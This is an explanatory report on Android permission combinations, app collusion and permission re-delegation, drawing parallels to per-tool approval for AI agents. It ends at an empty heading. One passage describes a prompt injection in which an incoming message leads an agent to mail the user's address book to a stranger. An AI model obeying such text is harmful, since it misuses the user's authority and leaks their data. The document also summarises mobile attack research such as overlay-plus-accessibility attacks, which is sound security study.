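# Mobile App Permission Combinations, App Collusion and Per-Tool Approval for AI Agents

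## How phones divide power among apps

A smartphone's operating system, such as Google's Android or Apple's iOS, keeps apps apart from one another and gives each few rights by default. To do more, such as read the contact list or record sound, an app must hold a permission, which is a right to use one protected resource, granted to that app alone. Two permissions that look harmless separately can let an app spy when it holds both. Users and app stores judge permissions app by app, but apps can pass data or requests to each other, so one app can use powers granted to another. When apps cooperate deliberately to do what none of them could do alone, security researchers call it collusion. Researchers have studied such combinations on phones since 2009. AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks for a user by calling on other software, now ask for approval in a similarly piecemeal way.

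### The sandbox

On older desktop systems, a program ran with all the rights of the person who started it. *Paradigm Regained* (Miller and Shapiro, 2003) gives the example of the card game Solitaire, which needs only a window, the player's clicks and perhaps one file for a saved game. On the Windows, Macintosh and Unix systems of the time, it could also search the player's email and sell what it found without breaking any of the system's rules.

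Phones, by contrast, assume that any app may be hostile. Android is built on Linux, an operating system that separates the people sharing a machine by giving each a numbered identity. Android gives every app its own identity, and this separation is called a sandbox. Android's *Application Sandbox* explains that if one app tries to read another's files, or to dial the phone without permission, the attempt fails because the app's identity lacks the privileges. The sandbox limited the damage from an early flaw in the web browser of the first Android phone, the T-Mobile G1. *Understanding Android Security* (Enck, 2009) reported that the flaw affected only the browser, whereas a similar flaw in the iPhone had let users replace parts of the underlying system.

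Google has since strengthened the separation between apps. Each app written for Android 9 or later runs under its own set of mandatory access rules, which, among other things, stop it from opening its private files to every other app on the phone. The rules still let apps communicate through the channels Android provides for that purpose.

### Permissions and their levels

Every Android app comes with a manifest, a file in which the developer declares the permissions that the app needs. When the app calls a protected function, the system looks for the matching permission and refuses the call if the app lacks it. Since August 2008, shortly before the first phone went on sale, Android has sorted permissions into levels:

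- Any app that requests a normal permission receives it, and the user has no decision to make. Changing the wallpaper is an example.
- A dangerous permission, such as recording audio, requires the user's consent.
- Only an app that carries the same developer's digital signature as the software defining a signature permission can obtain it. Android reserves this level for the most powerful functions, such as wiping the data of other apps.

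A fourth level, "signature or system", existed for compatibility with older software. *Permission Re-Delegation* (Felt, Wang and colleagues, 2011) treated it and signature as a single level.

A protection level describes a single permission, not what that permission allows when combined with another. Enck saw this gap within months of Android's launch and asked whether an application should be able to access both the microphone and the internet. Each permission has legitimate uses, but together they let an app work as a bugging device. Android had no way to express a rule about the pair. Its permission labels also didn't control where data went after an app had read it. That kind of control is called information-flow control, and its absence matters in almost every case that follows.

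### Consent at installation and consent at run time

In early versions of Android, users decided on an app's permissions once, at installation. They saw a list of the dangerous permissions the app requested and could either accept them all or cancel the installation. Enck remarked that this system of install-time permissions relied on users understanding the security implications, and researchers went on to study how people responded to such screens.

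*A Look at SmartPhone Permission Models* (Au, Zhou and colleagues, 2011) compared six phone systems. Android offered outside developers 75 permissions, Windows Phone 7 offered 15, and Apple's iOS had only one, for location. iOS asked users about location when an app first tried to use it. For everything else, Apple relied on staff who inspected apps before admitting them to its store. BlackBerry let users refuse individual permissions, but doing so broke many apps.

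With version 6.0, Android moved to run-time prompts, which ask the user for permission when an app first tries to use a protected resource. The user can refuse and still keep the app. According to Android's *Runtime permissions*, the reason for the change was that users can judge a request better when they see it in context. To limit the number of dialogs, the system groups related permissions, such as sending and receiving text messages.

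The examples from here on are two imaginary apps, an organiser that reads the contact list and a weather app that fetches forecasts from the internet. On a current Android phone, the organiser's first attempt to read contacts brings up a prompt. The weather app's internet access doesn't, because Android now classes it as a normal permission and grants it at installation. If the organiser's developer also declares internet access, the user still sees only the same prompt about contacts. The run-time model improved the timing of the question and gave users a real power to refuse, but they still consent to one permission at a time, as before. In this case, they are never asked about internet access, the permission that lets the organiser send contacts off the phone.

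### Intents, the messages between apps

An Android app is made up of components. Some are screens, and others work in the background, store data for sharing, or wait for announcements from elsewhere on the phone. Components communicate mainly through intents, Android's standard messages within and between apps. An intent can name its recipient, or it can name only an action, such as viewing a picture, and let the system find an installed app that performs it. Developers therefore don't have to write a picture viewer for every app.

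A developer can make a component private or require callers to hold some permission. If the developer does neither, any app on the phone may call the component. Enck pointed out that this default goes against an old security engineering principle that a system should refuse anything not expressly allowed.

Android also lets apps lend their rights on purpose. With a "pending intent", an app hands another app a prepared message, and when the recipient triggers it, the action runs with all the permissions of the app that prepared it. An app can also open a single database record, such as one picture, to an app that has no right to the rest. Both features are sensible, but they mean that a list of an app's permissions has never fully described what the app can do.

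### The confused deputy

The problem is older than phones. *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells a story, which Hardy described as nearly true, from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could run a compiler, a program that translates code, and name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also kept statistics on how people used the programming language, so the operators had given it the right to write files in its own directory. The company's billing records were in the same directory.

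One user learned the name of the billing file and gave it as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system let the compiler open the file because the compiler had permission to write there, and the billing records were lost.

Hardy considered the obvious repairs and found problems with each. The compiler could refuse to write to any file in that directory, but some users might have a legitimate reason to write there. It could refuse to write to the billing file by name, but then someone would have to change the compiler whenever a new sensitive file appeared. The code was correct when it was written, and became wrong only when the operators gave the compiler an additional right. Hardy attributed the fault to the compiler acting on two authorities, its own and that of the user who ran it, without being able to specify which one it was using for a given file. He preferred a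 design in which the user passes the compiler the right to write to one particular file along with the file's name, so that the compiler needs no wider right for that job.

A deputy is a program that uses its own rights on behalf of another program. On a phone, the deputy has permissions that the user granted, and the app that calls it has fewer.

Miller and Shapiro distinguish a program's permissions, which determine what it may do directly, from its authority, which covers every effect it can cause, including through other programs it is allowed to interact with. If Alice may read a file and Bob may not, but Alice sends Bob copies, then Bob has authority to read the file without permission to do so. This report uses *effective authority* in the same sense, to mean everything an app or agent can bring about, including through other apps or tools. *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou,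 Noble and colleagues, 2016) later formally defined both terms for a small programming language.

### Three ways in which permissions combine

The simplest way to move contacts off a phone needs only one app. An organiser app with access to both contacts and the internet can copy the address book to a server. A backup service does this with the user's consent. Sending the data to someone who should not have it is called exfiltration, and it requires the same permissions. The app's developer may not have written the code responsible, because most apps include other companies' code libraries, called SDKs, which run with the app's permissions.

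In the second case, the organiser has no internet access and its developer is honest, but it has a public component that looks up a contact for any app that calls it. Perhaps the developer meant the component for a companion app and forgot to restrict it. The weather app sends a request, receives a name and number, and can send them anywhere. Felt and colleagues call this permission re-delegation, in which an app with a permission performs a protected action for an app that lacks it, without the user's involvement. The organiser is the confused deputy. The user gave it permission to read contacts but did not give that permission to the weather app.

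Collusion can follow the same path, except that one developer, or two working together, publishes both apps and designs the organiser to hand over the address book. *Wild Android collusions* (Blasco, Chen and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes a colluding app, which exposes the resource deliberately, from a deputy, which does so through a programmer's mistake. The paper adds that the two are hard to tell apart in practice because they leave the same traces on the device. Collusion appeals to attackers because security software generally examines apps one at a time, and neither of these apps does anything alarming by itself.

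Colluding apps have more channels available than an attacker who can use only the public components of another developer's app. They can communicate through intents or a storage area that both can read. They can also use a covert channel, which passes data through a feature not meant for communication. For example, one app can change the volume setting and the other can read it.

Which defences can work also depends on whether an app is a deputy or a colluder. Felt and colleagues proposed reducing a deputy's permissions after it receives a message from a less privileged app. They explicitly excluded apps that obtain sensitive data independently, with their own permission, and then share it. A colluding organiser does this by reading the contacts before any other app has sent it a message, so every access check gives the correct result.

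### An upper bound on effective authority

A small model makes these cases comparable. Draw each app as a node and write its permissions beside it. Draw a link between two apps wherever a channel allows one to send the other data or requests. For an app A, collect A itself and every app that A can reach along the links, directly or through intermediaries. Then A can do no more than a single app could do if it held all the permissions of the whole group:

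effective authority of A ≤ what one app could do with P(A) ∪ P(B) ∪ P(C) ∪ …

where P(A) is the set of permissions that A holds, and B, C and so on are the apps that A can reach.

Suppose the organiser has {contacts}, the weather app has {internet} and a torch app has {camera}. If the organiser and the weather app are linked, the bound for each is {contacts, internet}, while the torch app stays at {camera}. If the torch app is then linked to the weather app, the bound for all three rises to {camera, contacts, internet}, although the torch app and the organiser have no direct connection. An update or a new installation can therefore raise the bound for apps that the user approved long ago, without a new prompt for those apps.

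The bound is usually too high because a deputy exposes only some of its functions. If the organiser's public component only returns the name for a number that the caller supplies, the weather app can put names to numbers it already has, but it cannot copy the address book, although the union of permissions would allow that. An app that can send requests but gets nothing back may cause an action, but it receives no data. Miller and Shapiro describe reasoning from the arrangement of permissions alone as an analysis that treats every program as hostile. Such an analysis can reliably rule out an access, but otherwise it shows only that the access may be possible. A more precise answer requires studying how the programs in between behave.

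On a real phone that extra work is hard to avoid. Many apps have public components and many have internet access, so the links may well join most of the phone's apps into one group, whose combined permissions include nearly every permission the user ever granted. The answer for every app would then be "maybe". A "no" is reliable only if the drawing contains all the links, and Miller and Shapiro's analysis sets aside covert channels, which are links that appear in no manifest.

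### Why combinations outrun review

Suppose a phone system has 20 permissions. A reviewer who considers them one at a time has 20 questions to answer, but there are 190 pairs (20 × 19 ÷ 2) and 1,140 triples (20 × 19 × 18 ÷ 6). Au and colleagues counted 75 permissions in Android 2.3.3, which make 2,775 pairs and 67,525 triples. That is too many questions for users to answer or for designers to write dialogs for.

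These figures overstate the task in one respect, because most combinations are harmless, such as vibrating the phone and changing the wallpaper. Stealing data requires one permission to read something private and another to send it out. If 8 of the 20 permissions are of the first kind and 3 of the second, 24 pairs deserve attention, and an expert could list them in an afternoon.

That shortcut works for the permissions of one app, but the number of combinations across apps grows with the number of apps installed. A phone with 10 apps that can read contacts but not reach the internet, and 40 that can reach the internet but not read contacts, has 400 pairs that could work together to send the address book off the phone. An app store reviewing one submission cannot know which other apps a customer will install.

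### The vocabulary for AI agents

An *AI agent* is a language model that carries out tasks by calling *tools*, which are functions such as reading a file, sending an email or fetching a web page. *Per-tool approval* means asking the user to allow each tool, or each call to a tool, separately. *Prompt injection* is text in a page, file or message that an agent reads and wrongly obeys as an instruction. An agent that can look up contacts and send email resembles the organiser with both permissions. If an incoming message induces it to mail the address book to a stranger, it acts as a deputy in Hardy's sense, using the user's rights on behalf of whoever wrote the message. The security company Semgrep drew the same parallel in a blog post, *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), and forecast that agents would multiply confusable deputies "at superhuman rates".

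## Permission pairs inside one app: Kirin and Cloak and Dagger

Later in 2009, Enck helped build the check he had found missing from Android. *On Lightweight Mobile Phone Application Certification* (Enck, Ongtang and McDaniel, 2009) described Kirin, a modified Android app installer that could reject an app for the combination of permissions it requested, even if each permission was unremarkable alone.

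### From a harm to a rule

The researchers borrowed a method from requirements engineering, the work of settling what a system must do or prevent before anyone builds it, rather than searching a list of permissions for suspicious pairs. For each thing on the phone worth protecting, such as the microphone or the text messages, they listed its legitimate uses and the ways an app could abuse it, then wrote a requirement to rule out the abuse. If Android could not enforce the requirement, they looked for a set of permissions that an offending app would have to declare and wrote a rule against that set.

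Secretly recording phone calls shows how this works. The app has to know that a call is in progress, switch on the microphone and send the recording somewhere. In the Android of 2009, that took permission to read the phone's state, to record audio and to use the internet, so a Kirin rule forbade any app from holding all three. A second rule covered apps that learned of calls by watching outgoing ones instead. Other rules in the set of nine included these:

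- An app must not combine location, internet access and the right to start when the phone starts, because it could then track the owner continuously.
- An app must not be able both to receive and to write text messages, because it could alter messages as they arrive.
- An app must not be able both to send and to write text messages, because it could send them and then remove the evidence.

When someone installed an app, Kirin read the manifest and compared it with each rule. An app failed if it declared everything a rule listed. The installer could then refuse the app, or warn the user and allow an override. Kirin never ran the app or examined its code, which kept the check fast enough for a phone.

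Experts had judged the combinations in advance, so the user didn't have to. Liang and Du later pointed out in *Permission-Combination-based Scheme for Android Mobile Malware Detection* that the rules are only as good as the experts' understanding of the threats. None of the nine rules covers contacts together with the internet, so the imaginary organiser app would pass whether it backed up the address book for its owner or sold it. A rule against that pair would also have blocked every legitimate backup service.

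### The test on 311 apps

The researchers ran Kirin on 311 of the most popular apps in the official Android store. Five had dangerous functions, and they advised extreme caution when installing them. Another five held dangerous combinations of permissions but had reasonable uses for them. If those five count as false alarms, Kirin wrongly stopped 1.6 per cent of the sample.

That is a low rate, but the more important figure is the share of malicious apps the rules would catch, and the test could not measure it because the sample consisted of popular apps, not known malware. Kirin also could not separate the five dangerous apps from the five reasonable ones, because both groups had failed in the same way. The researchers had to look at what the apps did. Kirin therefore worked as a filter for choosing which apps to review. A user who rejected a flagged app without a reviewer's help would have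 had about an even chance of rejecting a legitimate one.

Colluding apps could also get round Kirin, because it judged each app's manifest separately.

### What internet access adds to a rule

Many of the rules include internet access, which correctly describes part of the harm, but nearly every app has it, so it does little to distinguish malicious apps from honest ones. Suppose 40 out of 1,000 honest apps can record audio and read the phone's state, and 90 per cent of all apps, including 90 per cent of those 40, have internet access. Adding internet access to the rule then reduces the false alarms from 40 to 36.

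Real apps show the same pattern. Liang and Du compared 1,260 malicious Android apps with 741 apps they took to be honest. One combination of five permissions, covering internet access, two kinds of network information, the phone's state and external storage, appeared in 44.7 per cent of the malicious apps and 37.9 per cent of the honest ones. Another combined internet access, one kind of network information and the phone's state with reading and writing text messages. It appeared in 49.5 per cent of the malicious apps and only 3.1 per cent of the honest ones, and the text-message permissions accounted for nearly all the difference.

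Developers also ask for more permissions than their apps use. Au and colleagues traced this habit to Android's poor documentation of which functions need which permissions. Asking for too many ensures that the app will work, while working out the exact set takes effort and brings no obvious reward. Any rule based on manifests therefore flags apps by careless developers as well as malicious apps.

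### How the question about internet access disappeared

When Kirin appeared, Android still classed internet access as a dangerous permission and listed it for users at installation. In 2014, Google's Play Store shortened its permission screen and moved internet access off the main list. Google explained that apps typically use the internet. In 2015, Android 6.0 introduced run-time prompts but made internet access a normal permission, so the prompts did not cover it.

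The reasoning is defensible, since users learn very little from a question that almost every app raises and almost everyone answers with yes. But the same is true of Kirin's forbidden sets as of the organiser app. On a current phone, an app that matches the rule on recording calls asks its user only about the microphone and the phone's state, perhaps on different days. An app that matches the tracking rule asks only about location, because starting when the phone starts is also a normal permission.

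### Rules learned from malware

Experts wrote Kirin's rules by reasoning about harm. In 2014, Liang and Du built Droid Detective to find rules automatically. It counted how often each combination of one to six permissions occurred in each malware family (a group of related malicious apps). It kept a combination as a rule if it was at least 90 percentage points more common in that family than among honest apps. Liang and Du built the rules from 190 malicious and 340 honest apps, then tested them on 980 other malicious apps and 401 other honest ones.

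| Permissions in each rule | Malicious apps caught | Honest apps flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.6% | 50.6% |
| 2 | 95.8% | 55.9% |
| 3 | 94.4% | 44.6% |
| 4 | 94.5% | 38.7% |
| 5 | 90.5% | 38.9% |
| 6 | 83.6% | 12.5% |

In their summary, Liang and Du report detecting up to 96 per cent of malware and correctly recognising up to 88 per cent of benign apps, but no single setting achieved both. Rules built on single permissions caught the most malware but flagged half of the benign apps. Rules built on six permissions flagged an eighth of the benign apps but missed a sixth of the malware. Pairs caught slightly less malware than single permissions and flagged slightly more benign apps.

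Because malware is rare in a well-kept store, an error of 12.5 per cent means most flagged apps would be honest. If 10 of every 10,000 submitted apps were malicious, the six-permission rules would catch about 8 of them and also flag about 1,250 honest apps. A reviewer would have to clear about 150 honest apps to find each malicious one.

The learned rules are also less closely tied to danger than Kirin's. One rule for a malware family called Geinimi combines reading contacts, writing contacts and setting the wallpaper. Changing the wallpaper doesn't help steal an address book, so the rule is closer to a fingerprint of that family, and new malware need not match it. The collection dated from August 2010 to October 2011 and leaned heavily towards text-message fraud, with 571 of its 1,260 samples signing the victim up to paid services by text. Good results on such a collection don't carry over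 to malware with a different purpose.

### Cloak and Dagger: control of the screen

The pairs described so far join a permission to collect private data with one to send it out. *Cloak and Dagger* (Fratantonio, Qian and colleagues, 2017) describes a pair that instead lets an app control what the user sees and what the phone treats as the user's own actions, including granting permissions.

One permission in the Cloak and Dagger pair lets an app draw over other apps. Facebook Messenger used it for floating chat icons, and music players and weather apps used it for similar widgets. Cloak and Dagger found that 454 of the 4,455 top Play Store apps it checked requested this permission, although Android's documentation said that very few apps should.

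The other half is the accessibility service, which Android provides for software that helps people with disabilities. A screen reader has to know what the screen contains and which control the user has touched, and other aids press buttons for the user. Only 24 of the 4,455 apps used the service, and none was solely for people with disabilities. Most were security tools such as password managers and antivirus apps. Seventeen of the 24 also requested permission to draw over other apps.

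An attacker needs both rights to stay hidden. An app that can only draw over the screen can show a false picture, but it has trouble telling how the user responds, so it cannot keep the picture convincing. An app that has only the accessibility service can press buttons, but the user sees this happen. With both, the app can press buttons underneath a picture that it keeps up to date. Fratantonio and colleagues called this control of the "UI feedback loop", the cycle in which a user looks at the screen, acts and sees the result.

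Cloak and Dagger demonstrated two attacks that depend on the pair. In one, the app played a video while, behind the video, it installed a second app and turned on all of that app's permissions. In the other, the app laid a fake login form over the real one, saved the password and then completed the real login, so the user was logged in as expected.

The researchers' project page, *Cloak & Dagger* (2017), also describes attacks that needed only one of the permissions. An app that could draw over other apps could work out what a user typed. An app with accessibility access could read one-time login codes and, on a phone locked with a PIN, learn the PIN, unlock the phone and use it with the screen dark. Android's designers had tried to prevent some of this, for example by withholding the contents of password fields from accessibility services, but they let the services observe the keys of the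 on-screen keyboard. Combining the two permissions mainly helped conceal the attacks.

### How the app obtained both permissions

From Android 6.0, users normally had to open a special menu to let an app draw over others. Cloak and Dagger found that apps from the Play Store were an exception and received the permission automatically. Apps written for Android 6.0 or later also installed without showing a permission list, so users weren't told that these apps had the permission.

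The accessibility service was better protected. The user had to find the app in the phone's settings, turn on a switch and accept a warning. But an app that can draw over other apps can also draw over the settings. The researchers covered those screens with a harmless-looking tutorial whose buttons sat where the real ones were, and three taps on the tutorial gave the app its second permission. Android already let a button detect when another window covered it, but the app could get around this by leaving the OK button uncovered and hiding only the text that explained what it authorised.

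The model of effective authority that treats an app's own permissions as a fixed set does not cover this case. The app used a permission that nobody had consciously granted to get the user to grant a second one unknowingly, and with both it could turn on the rest. Counting the permissions that the user approved at the start would have missed nearly all of what the app could eventually do.

The researchers submitted a test app that requested both permissions and contained undisguised code for downloading and running other programs. It passed Google's store review within hours.

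### Twenty people who noticed nothing

To find out whether users would notice, the researchers recruited 20 people at their research institution, including doctoral students and administrative staff. They told the participants that they were testing whether a new security mechanism had noticeable effects. Each participant did two tasks on a supplied phone. One was to click through the tutorial and watch its video of about 20 seconds, and the other was to log in to Facebook with a test account. Participants did each task twice, once with the attack running and once without, in random order.

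None of the 20 participants suspected an attack. Eighteen saw no difference between the two logins, and the other two noticed glitches caused by faults in the prototype. When the researchers explained the attack to these two and repeated the experiment, neither could tell which run was real. At the end, the researchers told all the participants that the app was malicious and let them explore the phone, but nobody worked out what had happened. One participant found the second app, disguised as a parental control tool from Google, and took it for part of the system.

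With 20 participants, zero detections is compatible with a true detection rate of up to about 14 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. People might also look harder at their own phone and account. On the other hand, unlike victims outside a laboratory, the participants had a clean run to compare with and knew they would be asked about differences.

Two participants could say what drawing over other apps allowed and five could describe the accessibility service, but no one knew about both. Even if Android had asked them to approve the two permissions side by side, they would not have known enough to see why the combination mattered.

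### Google's response in 2017

Google promptly acknowledged the findings but decided not to fix some of the reported bugs. Android 7.1.2 removed overlays, the windows drawn over other apps, whenever a list of an app's ordinary permissions was on the screen. It did not remove them from the separate menus for drawing over apps and for accessibility, so an app could still obtain the second permission the same way. After press coverage in May 2017, a Google spokesperson told Engadget and other outlets that the company had updated its Play Protect service "to detect and prevent the installation of these apps" (*Android exploit adds secret, thieving layers to your phone*, 2017), and that the coming version, Android O, already contained further protections.

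The researchers asked Google to stop granting the overlay permission automatically and to vet thoroughly any app that requested both the overlay and accessibility permissions. They understood that Google was reluctant to make the first change because apps with hundreds of millions of users, such as Facebook, relied on overlays, and a new prompt would inconvenience those users. They also proposed letting developers mark a button or field as sensitive. Android would then keep other apps' windows off the screen while the user interacted with it, and would stop accessibility services from pressing it.

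### Restrictions on accessibility services up to 2026

Google later restricted the two permissions separately. Android 8, the final version of Android O, kept apps' overlays beneath critical parts of the system such as the status bar. Android 12 blocked most touches that pass through one app's opaque window into another app. Android 13 made users lift an extra restriction before they could give accessibility access to an app from outside an app store.

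Abuse of accessibility continued. Help Net Security's *Google limits Android accessibility API to curb malware abuse* describes the latest restriction as a response to years of misuse by banking Trojans, malicious apps that pose as useful ones and steal from bank accounts. The restriction is part of Advanced Protection Mode, an optional setting introduced with Android 16, which The Hacker News' *Android Accessibility API Security* (2026) compares to Apple's Lockdown Mode because users give up some functions for safety. In March 2026, a test version of Android 17 extended the mode to accessibility. According to Android Authority's *Android 17 Beta 2 starts clamping down on apps that misuse accessibility*, with the mode on, the phone refuses the service to apps not classed as accessibility tools and withdraws it from those that already have it. Screen readers keep working.

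For people who turn the mode on, this stops ordinary apps from using the pair, because those apps can no longer get the accessibility service. The reports describe no new limit on overlays and no rule that covers the two permissions together. An app that counts as an accessibility tool can still hold both. With the mode off, users can give the accessibility service to any app, as Android Authority found in an earlier test version.

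A rule against the pair would have affected most of the same apps, since 17 of the 24 apps that used the accessibility service in the 2017 sample also drew over other apps. Some apps have good reasons for using the service. heise online's *Android 17* gives the example of the password manager Bitwarden, which uses it to find the fields it should fill in. A rule naming both permissions would also miss an app that holds only the accessibility permission, even though that service can put windows on the screen without the separate right to draw over apps. When Android Authority tried dynamicSpot, an app that shows floating pop-ups, on the test version, the mode blocked it because it needs the accessibility service to display them.

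Developers can also protect their own apps. By Android 16 they had an optional flag, like the one proposed in 2017, that hides chosen parts of an app from services not classed as accessibility tools. Such measures help only if developers use them. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied how website content reaches accessibility services through Android browsers such as Firefox, Brave and Edge, and found that sensitive personal information leaked. Most developers had not adopted the available protections, either because they didn't work well or because they made the content harder to use.

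## Permission re-delegation: using another app's permissions

In permission re-delegation, an app that lacks a permission gets another app to use it on its behalf, whereas the Cloak and Dagger app collected permissions for itself. Felt and colleagues named the problem in 2011, measured how many Android apps were vulnerable to it and built a defence into the operating system. The defence stopped every attack they tried, but it would also have disrupted useful cooperation between apps.

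### How an honest app becomes a deputy

A developer can turn an app into a deputy in three ways:

- The developer leaves an internal component open to other apps by accident, as the organiser's developer did with the contact lookup.
- The developer opens a component on purpose, but another program calls it in a situation the developer didn't foresee, as happened with Hardy's compiler.
- The developer tries to share a limited part of a power but gets the limit wrong, or chooses one that conflicts with the system's own rules. An app might offer to send text messages for other apps, but only to approved numbers, and then check the numbers badly.

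Felt and colleagues argued that a defence could not rely on developers to prevent permission re-delegation, because most developers are not security experts and the harm falls on the phone's owner, not on the app that served as the deputy. The defences that other researchers and Google later built differ mainly in whether they rely on developers.

### The survey of 872 apps

To see how common the conditions for re-delegation were, the researchers examined the 16 core apps in Android 2.2, the 756 most popular free apps in Google's store and the 100 most popular paid ones. They searched the apps' manifests for apps that held permissions for sensitive resources and had a public component. They counted only components that can run in the background, where a user would not notice a request, and ignored components that required the caller to hold a permission. Of the 872 apps, 320 (37 per cent)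 met both conditions, including 11 of the 16 core apps.

The 37 per cent are apps at risk, and many may be harmless, because an open component need not use any of its app's permissions. An app can also check its caller's permissions while it runs, which the manifest doesn't show, but this explains little of the figure. Among 50 randomly chosen apps with public components, the researchers found only one that used such a check to protect a background component.

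### Fifteen vulnerabilities in the phone's own apps

Felt and colleagues then looked for actual vulnerabilities in the 11 core apps at risk. They wrote a tool that mapped which functions in an app call which others and searched for routes from a public component to a protected system function. For each route, they built a test app to see whether the attack worked.

"Permission Re-Delegation: Attacks and Defenses" reports 15 vulnerabilities in five apps (Settings, Desk Clock, Phone, Music and Launcher, which displays the home screen). Every Android 2.2 phone had these vulnerabilities. The attacks that used them all ran in the background and gave the user no sign that one app was controlling another.

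The Settings app contained an ordinary example of this mistake. When a user tapped the switch for Wi-Fi, Bluetooth or GPS, the Settings screen sent a message to another component of the same app, which turned that feature on or off. That component accepted the same message from any app, so an app with no permissions could turn on location tracking, even though Android requires a dangerous permission to change any of these settings.

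Any app could ask Desk Clock to start an alarm with no end time. The phone then rang, vibrated and stayed awake until the user shut Desk Clock down. The Phone app silenced an incoming call when it received a message that the app's developers expected only the system to send.

None of these examples steals data, but the search was unlikely to find one that did, because the researchers tested only functions with a visible effect so that they could tell whether an attack had succeeded. Their tool also missed some kinds of paths through an app's code, and Android's documentation of permissions was incomplete. The fifteen vulnerabilities they found are therefore a minimum. The Android team confirmed and fixed several of them after the researchers reported them.

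The researchers did not run the same search on the popular apps from the store, but they examined by hand 20 apps chosen at random from the 872. Four had components that their developers had apparently exposed by accident. One of these accepted the location of a file, on the phone or on the internet, and loaded that file as an update to the app. The developer seems to have expected requests only from the browser, after a visit to the developer's own website.

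### IPC Inspection

Their defence is called IPC Inspection, after inter-process communication, the technical name for messages between running programs. It treats an app that has received a message as possibly acting for the sender, and lets it do only what both apps could do. It works as follows:

1. When an app starts, its current permissions are the ones the user granted.
2. When the app receives a message from another app, the system reduces the recipient's current permissions to those that both apps hold at that moment.
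3. The sender's permissions stay the same.
4. When the recipient calls a protected function, the system checks its current permissions and refuses the call if the necessary one has gone.

If R is the sender and D the recipient, the second step is:

P(D) after the message = P(D) before ∩ P(R) before

The symbol ∩ means the intersection of two sets, here the permissions found in both. If the weather app asks the organiser to look up a contact, the lookup fails, because the weather app has no contacts permission and the organiser loses its own when it receives the request. The organiser's developer doesn't have to do anything to block the lookup.

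Applied literally, the rule would let any app disable another by sending it a message. The researchers added two protections against this. An app can list the senders it will accept messages from, or the permissions a sender must hold. The system can also start a new copy of the recipient to handle a request. Only the copy loses permissions, so the original keeps working normally. Some apps, such as a music player that keeps track of one playlist, can't run twice. These lose permissions with each message from a less privileged app and recover them only when they restart.

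Replies don't reduce anyone's permissions. If the organiser sends back an answer, the weather app keeps all the permissions it had when it asked.

### A request that passes through two apps

A request can reach its deputy through an intermediary. For example, the weather app might send a request to a travel planner, which then sends one to the organiser. The weather app has permission for location and the camera. The planner has permission for contacts, location and the camera, and the organiser has permission for contacts, location and text messages.

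| | Weather app | Travel planner | Organiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | location, camera | contacts, location, camera | contacts, location, text messages |
| After the weather app messages the planner | location, camera | location, camera | contacts, location, text messages |
| After the planner messages the organiser | location, camera | location, camera | location |

The organiser ends up with location alone, the only permission all three apps held at the start. If the planner had contacted the organiser without first hearing from the weather app, the organiser would have kept contacts as well, because the planner would still have had that permission. The weather app's lack of access to contacts affects the organiser even though the two never communicate directly. Felt and colleagues call this property transitivity. The weather app gains no extra access by sending its request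 through a more privileged app.

Both senders in the example could use the camera, but the organiser did not gain that permission, because an intersection can only remove permissions. If a torch app with only the camera permission now sends a message to the same copy of the organiser, that copy will have no permissions left.

In the earlier model of effective authority, linking two apps raised the bound on what each could do to the union of their permissions. IPC Inspection returns that bound to the requesting app's own permissions for the requests it covers.

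### What the rule costs

IPC Inspection stopped all the attacks the researchers had built on Android 2.2. However, its rule also applies to the many apps that call each other for good reasons.

One of their examples is Beer Cloud, an app that found nearby bars serving a particular beer. It identified beers by calling ZXing, a popular barcode scanner, so it did not need the camera permission itself. Under IPC Inspection, ZXing would lose its camera permission when Beer Cloud called it. Beer Cloud would have to request the permission, although it never uses the camera directly. Users would then be granting camera access to an app that had worked without it, which defeats the purpose of a permission system. ZXing already asked the user before it acted, so in this case the rule would have added no security.

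Two other apps would have faced similar changes. Blackmoon File Browser let users share files through Gmail and would have needed internet access to keep doing so. ScrobbleDroid, which posted a user's listening history to a website, would have needed four more permissions to keep communicating with Android's Music app. The part of Music that it used did not need all four, but IPC Inspection compares the permissions of whole apps.

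Of the 20 apps in the random sample, 11 offered services to other apps on purpose, called on other apps, or did both. The researchers expected any changes that the developers of these apps might need to make to be small. A sample of 20 gives only a rough estimate, but it suggests that cooperation between apps was common on Android by then.

Felt and colleagues proposed a way to avoid the extra permissions. When a request would cause a refusal, the phone could ask the user whether to let the two apps use the resource together on that occasion. They did not build this for Android, but it would suit current phones, which have run-time prompts, better than it suited the phones of 2011. A Beer Cloud user would then see a camera prompt naming both apps, instead of giving one of them permanent access. The drawback is that users would see more prompts, and for each they would have to judge a relationship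 between two apps, which is harder than judging one app.

### The designs they rejected

The researchers rejected other known techniques that could have addressed re-delegation, mostly because of their two main requirements. The defence had to work without the developer's help and for apps written in any programming language.

Hardy preferred capabilities, which are tokens that cannot be forged and that each give the holder a particular right. A deputy could ask the calling app for a token and use it for the job, so that it never acted on its own rights by mistake. But the problem came from badly written deputies, which could still use their own tokens.

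Taint tracking labels data from the requester and follows the labels through the deputy. If labelled data reaches a protected function, the system can detect that another app influenced the call. However, some requests trigger an action merely by arriving, without the deputy reading any data from them. To catch these requests, the system would also have to track the deputy's decisions, which would slow programs more than tenfold. The labels would also spread to almost everything, so the system would refuse calls unrelated to the request.

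Stack inspection comes from Java. When a program calls a protected function, the system checks the chain of functions waiting for that call to finish, and refuses the call if any of them belongs to untrusted code. This works while the chain is unbroken. But Android apps often send messages between their own components to complete a single job, and each message starts a new chain, so the check can't find the original requester. IPC Inspection applies similar logic to messages between apps, where the system can always identify the sender.

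### What gets past the rule

The researchers left three gaps on purpose.

IPC Inspection ignores replies, so it would not prevent an attack in which an app with many permissions asks a less privileged app for information and receives a malicious answer that might cause it to do something harmful. Applying IPC Inspection to replies would have disabled Beer Cloud completely. After ZXing returned a barcode, Beer Cloud would have lost its location permission, because ZXing did not have it, and could no longer have looked for nearby bars.

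The rule fully covers actions, but it does not cover data that an app fetched before the request arrived. To see how much this mattered, Felt and colleagues classified 142 protected Android functions. They found that 84 performed an action, such as sending a text message, and 58 returned data. Among the functions that required more than a normal permission, nearly 70 per cent performed actions.

**Malicious deputies.** A dishonest app could save a request and carry it out later, once it has its full permissions back. The researchers were not concerned about this, because a malicious app could misuse its permissions without any request. That reasoning holds for an app acting alone, but not for two that collude.

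### Quire: recording who asked

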